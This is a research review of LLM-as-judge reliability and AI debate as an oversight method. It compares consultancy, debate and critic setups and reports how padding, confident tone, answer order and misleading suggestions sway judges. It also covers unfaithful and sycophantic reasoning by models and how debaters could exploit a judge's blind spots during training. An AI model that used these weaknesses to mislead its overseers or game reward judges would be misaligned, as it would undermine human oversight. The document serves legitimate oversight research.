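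### Reasoning that defends the suggestion

Asking a judge to reason should help if it uses the reasoning to check the advocate. But the judge might instead choose the advocate's answer first and then produce reasons for it. In that case, more reasoning would make the verdict look better supported without making it more accurate, and a prompt should help only if it makes the judge examine the evidence before choosing an answer.

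Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied this in five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, the judges compared two paraphrased summaries written by the same language model. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarisation method, then swapped the labels. Because the summaries were equivalent, a good judge should have called most pairs a tie regardless of the labels.

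The judges were prompted in three ways. In the first, the judge gave a verdict with a short explanation. In the second, it was told to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, it wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could not revise.

After the judges had ruled with swapped labels, the researchers revealed the true ones. Judges that gave direct verdicts changed them in 76% to 85% of cases, and judges that followed the criteria did so in 76% to 82%. Judges that had to write their evidence first changed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases.

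The criteria made judges more vulnerable to superficial cues. Padding one summary with redundant text raised the probability that a judge preferred it by 9 to 14 percentage points with the criteria, 4 to 11 without them, and at most 2 when the judge wrote its evidence first. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects. A judge can easily cite length as evidence of completeness, or confidence as evidence of fluency, so the criteria may have given judges reasons for a preference that came from the cue.

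Writing evidence first may help less where an answer is simply right or wrong. Without labels, judges using that method declared 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, which is sensible for equivalent summaries but impossible when the judge has to pick A, B, C or D. Ties explain at most part of the method's advantage, though, because judges that followed the criteria also declared many ties and still responded most to padding and confident wording. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

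Their evidence that the explanations changed is weaker than their evidence that the verdicts did. They report that when labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, 0.75 would mean that the two explanations were close to opposite in meaning, which is implausible for explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries.

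Feng, Chen and colleagues divided the written reasoning of three small models into ten parts and estimated from the models' internal states which answer each model favoured after each part. When a model eventually followed the suggestion, its preference for the suggested answer typically grew as it reasoned. If it leaned toward the suggestion early but recovered, its preference moved steadily away from that answer.

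When models recovered, they seldom rejected the suggestion explicitly, and most of the written reasoning did not mention it. When they gave in on factual questions, the most common pattern was inconsistency: the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and the model then abruptly chose the suggested one. In these cases the reasoning did not even rationalize the final answer. Invented facts and faulty calculations were less common.

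### Does longer reasoning protect a judge?

Reasoning usually helps on factual questions, but not for every model. The table gives the percentage of right answers that models in the experiment by Feng, Chen and colleagues abandoned for a wrong suggestion, first when they answered directly and then when they reasoned in writing.

| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
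| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1, then 17.2 | 16.0, then 25.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9, then 14.5 | 50.4, then 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1, then 23.9 | 77.3, then 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5, then 25.1 | 50.7, then 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5, then 1.3 | 21.8, then 11.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3, then 8.2 | 83.9, then 20.7 |

Five models became harder to mislead, and Qwen-2.5-7B improved the most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became easier to mislead, whether the suggestion came from the user or the professor. The o3-mini comparison is less clear because that model reasons internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

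In experiments with judges, reasoning usually reduces the influence of misleading cues but does not eliminate it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested cues such as answer order and a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. Turning reasoning on raised performance from 83–91% to 91–94%, excluding a harder test in which one answer was longer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models resisted false claims about majority opinion better than ordinary models on factual questions, but only about as well on questions of human preference. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still lost a lot of accuracy. In its reasoning, it first evaluated the answers independently, then noted the conflict with the majority and revised its criteria to agree.

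How long a model reasons seems to matter less than what its reasoning starts from. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that reason about images and found that how long they reasoned was not consistently related to how often they gave in to users. On a reasoning-heavy task, the researchers replaced the reasoning a model wrote under pressure with the reasoning it had written without pressure, and most of the answers that had followed the user reverted.

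A judge should therefore do better if it works out its answer before it sees the advocate's case. The "answer first" instruction in JUPE did not allow this. Asking the judge to reason more after it has read the case protects it less, and in one test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, it made GPT-4.1 rely more on an earlier score.

Huang, Bie and colleagues also had some success telling models to first set a standard for how they would approach a question, then answer with that standard in mind. On questions that first asked for a comparison with a number, the share of anchored questions fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. But on questions preceded by an unrelated number, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. Planning may help a model resist a number it has just discussed, but not one it has only read.

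### Why one prompt can have opposite effects

Several of these explanations may apply to the same verdict. In the Canadian example, the case for Toronto interferes with the model's retrieval of Ottawa. A judge with only vague knowledge of the capital has little to weigh against that case. The prompt presents the case as help, which makes the judge more likely to accept it, and any reasoning the judge then writes starts from Toronto. A prompt that addresses only one of these causes would leave the others in place, so it would probably succeed only partly.

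Lack of knowledge does not easily explain why a prompt would make a judge worse. A warning should do little to help a judge that cannot find the flaw in an argument, but it also gives the judge no new reason to agree. Interference from the text does not easily explain the effect either, unless the prompt repeats the answer the judge is meant to avoid.

Differences in how models defer are a better explanation. When Kim and Khashabi moved the same arguments from a conversation to a side-by-side comparison, GPT-4o mini adopted the opposing answer more often, with its overall rate rising from 37.6% to 46.1%, while the other seven models adopted it less often. The reversal was statistically significant. Models also differ in which cues affect them. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models and found that Kimi-K2.5 best resisted claims about majority opinion and expert endorsement, while GLM-5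 best resisted sycophancy. A prompt that reduces the weight of one cue may therefore help one model but not another, and may do harm if it makes a different cue more prominent.

Rationalization can explain why a prompt has opposite effects on different judges when it changes how they reason, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the five models that improved. It cannot explain why the 2024 warnings raised Llama2's influence score and lowered Mixtral's, because neither judge wrote any reasoning. The two models may have responded differently to the system prompt, or the result may come from Llama2's doubtful baseline. Llama2's larger rise after five solved examples needs another explanation, such as the model copying a pattern in those examples.

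## What the results mean for debate as a form of oversight

A warning leaves the judge alone with the advocate and asks it to be more careful. Debate instead changes what the judge reads. The case for it consists of three claims and a conclusion:

1. A lone advocate misleads the judge because nobody answers it.
2. An opponent supplies grounds for doubt that the judge can check.
3. The judge checks them.
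4. Its verdicts therefore follow the truth.

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder for a debater than refuting a lie. Even if they are right, the judge may not check anything, and the experiments with prompts give reason to doubt that it will. Most judges that responded to a warning became stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Several arguments in one prompt

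Anagnostidis and Bulian tested whether hearing more sides helps judges. They put explanations for several options into one prompt, as if the judge read the case for Toronto next to the case for Ottawa. The judges told right explanations from wrong ones better than when they read a single explanation, but they were still less accurate than with no explanations, even though the advocate had reference material for three of the eight question sets. The paper plots this result without giving the exact numbers.

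However, one model wrote all the explanations separately, so unlike in a debate, none of them pointed out a flaw in another. The test provides evidence against the idea that a variety of arguments is enough, but little evidence about rebuttal.

### One advocate or two

Courts have long had to decide how far a judge should give way to advocates. Suttle and Lillis explain that the right to be heard means little if the judge cannot be persuaded, so a judge who has decided in advance cannot give a fair hearing. But the decision also has to be the judge's own, because a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate ignores the merits of the case.

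The experiments tested 20 judge configurations on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. In the main experiment, the judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocate models. In a second experiment, it first decided from the facts alone and then read a single argument for the opposite result.

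The table shows six of the judges. The first column of figures shows how far the more successful advocate's win rate exceeded 50%, averaged over all pairs of advocates. The next is the share of verdicts that changed when the two sides swapped places in the prompt. The last is the share of decisions that changed after one opposing argument.

| Judge | Successful advocate's lead (points) | Changed when order reversed | Changed by one argument |
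|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 11.0 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.8 | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 18.5 | 24% | 74% |
| Magistral Small | 10.9 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 8.9 | 58% | 82% |

A single argument changed GPT-5-nano's answer 82% of the time, and reversing the order of the arguments changed more than half of its verdicts, even though the first column alone makes it look the hardest to sway. It probably could not tell which of the two arguments was stronger, so neither settled the verdict and something irrelevant did. Gemini's steadiness seems more likely to reflect its own assessment, because neither a single argument nor the order changed its answers much.

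Adding an opponent can therefore stop a judge from simply following one advocate, but it doesn't necessarily make the judge better. The benefit may be larger for more capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it read the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its own decision. Suttle and Lillis think hearing two sides largely removes this tendency to agree with the user, because there is no single user position to agree with.

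### When the debaters hold the evidence

Debate's early successes came from experiments in which the judge lacked the evidence. Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that only the debaters could read, with two possible answers to each. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Language-model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without help, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were.

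Those judges received verified evidence as well as an argument about it. When Kenton and colleagues also tested weaker judges that saw the same problem as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over consultancy. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on reading questions also weakens when the judge can see the passage. Some of the early gain therefore probably came from giving judges evidence, which is useful but does not show that a judge can assess an argument it finds difficult.

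### A critic for code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested debate in a setting where the judge could see all the evidence. The judge saw the problem and an answer from a stronger model, the proposer, and had to rule the answer right or wrong. In consultancy, the proposer also defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic. The critic decided whether it agreed with the answer and then argued for that position, so it was more like a second checker than an opponent with an assigned side.

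The tasks were 976 programming problems, which hidden tests could grade, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight even if one kind is rare:

F1 for right answers = 2 × right accepted / (2 × right accepted + all errors)

F1 for wrong answers = 2 × wrong rejected / (2 × wrong rejected + all errors)

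Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores on right answers and on wrong answers. In one pairing, 73.7% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would be 73.7% accurate. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.42, because its F1 score on wrong answers would be zero.

The table gives debate's gain over consultancy in points of macro-F1. We calculated the rejection rates from the paper's error counts and list them for consultancy first, then debate. The rates are approximate for two pairings because the Gemini proposer's answers were not always the same in both formats, and Qwen3-4B judged more problems under consultancy than under debate.

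| Debater and judge | Task | Gain | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 39%, then 67% | 5%, then 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 51%, then 78% | 1%, then 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 30%, then 53% | 4%, then 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 58%, then 58% | 7%, then 5% |
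| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 62%, then 57% | 16%, then 12% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The other two results make a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. A simpler judge prompt cut the gain for Qwen3.5-35B to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

With the critic, Qwen3.5-35B gained 14 points in macro-F1 and 7.4 points in accuracy, as its error rate fell from 19.5% to 12.1%. More importantly, the critic made this judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones (its discriminability rose from about 1.40 to 2.12), which the warnings had mostly failed to do.

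The lone advocate's defence helped the judge recognise correct answers, but it also made incorrect ones look better. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answers to the logic puzzles, it accepted 19 of 47 wrong ones and rejected 25 of 72 right ones. After reading the proposer's defence, it accepted 33 of the wrong ones but rejected only 3 of the right ones, so its total errors fell from 44 to 36. Adding the critic cut the number of wrong answers it accepted to 22.

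It seems to matter that the second model examines the disputed answer, since more text does not explain the gains. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer without seeing the first consultant's. Qwen3.5-35B's score rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and Qwen3-4B's fell by 5.6.

### When the critic has something to offer

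Debate helped where the critic classified the answers better than the judge could from the answer alone. The debater was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage did not predict where debate helped, although it is often given as a reason to expect debate to work.

We calculate from the paper's counts that the critic's macro-F1 was at least 12 points above the lone judge's in the three pairings that gained. The critic scored less than one point above Qwen3-4B and about six points below gpt-oss-20B, and a judge gains nothing from adopting the opinion of a less accurate critic.

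A stronger judge also benefits less from the critic. When the 122-billion-parameter model replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better under consultancy. With the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Debate therefore helped most when the judge was clearly weaker than the critic but still strong enough to use its criticism.

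Critics also miss errors. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a critic, endorsed 24 of the 47 wrong answers from another copy of itself. In most of these cases, it had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer within that framing. A debate opponent that shares the advocate's misunderstanding gives the judge no objection to check.

### Does the judge check the objection?

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one success and one failure from these experiments. In the success, a program had to build a tree (a branching structure of connected points) whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The smallest possible total for *n* points is 2*n* − 1, but the program treated only requests below *n* as impossible.

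Without the critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again and tried a new case with three points and a requested total of 3. The judge rejected the program because the smallest possible total is 5, so the program should have refused. The judge did not need to solve the whole problem, because the critic had reduced the dispute to one small calculation.

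In the failure, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right output was 1. The critic correctly identified zero as the problem, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, responded with a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have. The judge then dismissed the objection and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

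The researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' written verdicts to measure how common each behaviour was. The three judges that gained had done their own checking in 91% to 100% of their correct debate verdicts. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges more often summarised the critic's statement as testimony instead of verifying it.

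This is weaker evidence than the scores. No person checked the reviewer's labels, and the rates cover only correct verdicts. Qwen3.5-35B also did its own checking in 99% of its correct consultancy verdicts. It still accepted most wrong answers in that format, so checking evidently helps only if the judge checks the right thing.

The scores do not show whether the judges verified the criticism or deferred to it. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, but a judge that copied the critic would also have matched it. On the logic puzzles, the Gemini critic endorsed ten wrong answers and the Gemini judge accepted ten, though the totals do not show whether they were the same ten. The judge did not copy the critic every time, since the critic rejected one right answer and the judge rejected none.

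Copying the critic would have done little harm in this experiment because the critic was free to give its own assessment. It would be a serious weakness if the critic were trying to mislead the judge. The judge would then be following a different advocate and would be no more independent than before.

### One critique was enough

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings that benefited, judges that read only the answer and this statement gave the same verdict as judges that read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems judged by Qwen3.5-35B, the shorter format used about half as many tokens per task as the full debate.

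So a developer can probably skip the rebuttals when labelling answers. But the judge could test these objections directly, by tracing a program or comparing cells in a grid. Rebuttals might matter more when the objection itself is hard to assess. Elasky and colleagues also did not test whether rebuttals help when the debaters are in training.

### Contested factual claims

Programs and puzzles have unusually clear answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and was given sources to cite. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time.

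Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Qwen2.5-7B judged 70.7% of the claims correctly after debate, 19.0 points more than after consultancy. Its accuracy after consultancy, about 52%, was close to the 50% it would have scored by always believing the consultant. GPT-4o judged 69.8% correctly after debate. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of their human participants, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew that background.

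The human judges started with their own views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B shows that a model doesn't have to be large to benefit from debate. But debate's advantage would probably be smaller if it were compared with a consultant that chose its own side. Elasky and colleagues used that fairer baseline, which makes their gains more impressive.

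### Is the fault in consultancy or in the judge?

The prompts' failure can be interpreted in two ways. One is that it is mainly evidence against consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate. A critic can show the judge where the error is, which a general warning does not do. On this interpretation, developers should add an opponent to argue against the advocate instead of looking for better warnings.

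Results for Qwen3.5-35B support this, since the prompt's wording mattered much less in debate, where a critic is present, than in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues' original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to verify the program itself. When they removed these and two related instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate.

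They attribute the rise in consultancy to removing sceptical wording that had made the judge overrule right answers, but their counts do not fit that explanation. With that wording, the judge had wrongly rejected only 3.5% of all answers. Accepting all of those right answers would have raised its macro-F1 to only about 0.73, so the judge must also have accepted fewer wrong answers once the wording was gone.

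The two other deleted instructions may be the reason. One required a concrete failing input before the judge could mark a program wrong, and the other was to lean toward "correct" when in doubt. Such instructions can make acceptance the default even in a prompt that sounds sceptical.

The other reading is that the prompts exposed a weakness in the judge that also affects debate. A judge that cannot tell a sound argument from a fluent one will have the same difficulty with two arguments. GPT-5-nano's dependence on order fits this reading, as does gpt-oss-20B's invented rule for zero. gpt-oss-20B also remained sensitive to wording in debate, where the simpler prompt lowered its macro-F1 by 5.5 points, partly because more of its verdicts came in a format the researchers' program could not read.

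People have a similar weakness. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 human judges each read a debate about a detective story. Altering one side's rhetoric shifted verdicts in its favor by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only the altered debates that had swayed at least one language-model judge, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller.

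Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 improved substantially once they had a specific objection to examine, which suggests that consultancy is the problem for judges like these. For gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5-nano, the problem seems to be the judge itself. A judge's response to a critical prompt doesn't show which group it belongs to. Qwen3.5-35B did worse with the sceptical wording but gained from debate, while gpt-oss-20B did better with that wording but gained almost nothing from debate.

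### When verdicts become rewards

Suppose a model in training earns 1 point when the judge accepts its answer and 0 when the judge rejects it. At Qwen3.5-35B's rates under consultancy, a right answer would earn 0.95 points on average and a wrong one 0.61, so the model would gain only 0.34 points by being right. Under debate, a wrong answer would earn 0.33, which raises the gain from being right to 0.62.

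The share of rewarded answers that are wrong also matters, and it would be about 19% under consultancy and 11% under debate. Training makes rewarded answers more common, so a kind of error that the judge overlooks will appear more often, and the judge will then reward it more often. Occasionally rejecting a correct answer does not compound this way.

Debate also appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a whole system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 in which training by debate helps to produce an honest model. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, the sketch depends on debate supplying a reward signal that developers can trust.

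Debate also relies on the assumptions that training will settle on good play, that the model will explore enough strategies to find it, and that obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate, will not win. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to make such arguments less likely to win.

Elasky and colleagues tested only whether debate improves the judge's labels, and it did in three of five pairings. In those three, the judges still accepted between 22% and 47% of wrong answers after a debate. The researchers did not train any model on the verdicts, so the experiment does not show how many more wrong answers the judges would accept once a debater had learned what they overlook.

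### Checks for each judge

Debate helped some pairings of judge and critic but not others, so developers need to test the pair they plan to use. Elasky and colleagues recommend starting with a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong. If the critic does not classify these answers better than the judge does alone, debate is unlikely to help. If the critic does better, developers should run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge verifies the criticism.

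The set should not be too small. With 47 wrong answers, as in the Claude Opus pairing, a rejection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. About 400 wrong answers would reduce the margin to 5 points. For both kinds of error, developers should compare debate with both consultancy and the judge's verdict on the answer alone.

Reading transcripts will not reliably distinguish a judge that verifies from one that copies. A more direct test is to show the judge some wrong answers with a true objection and some right answers with a false but plausible one. A judge that checks should accept the true objections and dismiss the false ones, while one that defers to critics will accept both. Critics invent objections to code often enough to make this test realistic. In the three programming pairings, they wrongly rejected right answers in 3% to 11% of all cases.

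Swapping the order of the two sides, where the format allows it, would expose a judge that, like GPT-5-nano, is swayed by the order. Repeating the test with a second wording of the judge's prompt would show whether debate's advantage comes partly from a prompt that puts consultancy at a disadvantage. A developer who changes the judge, the critic or the type of task would need to run these checks again.
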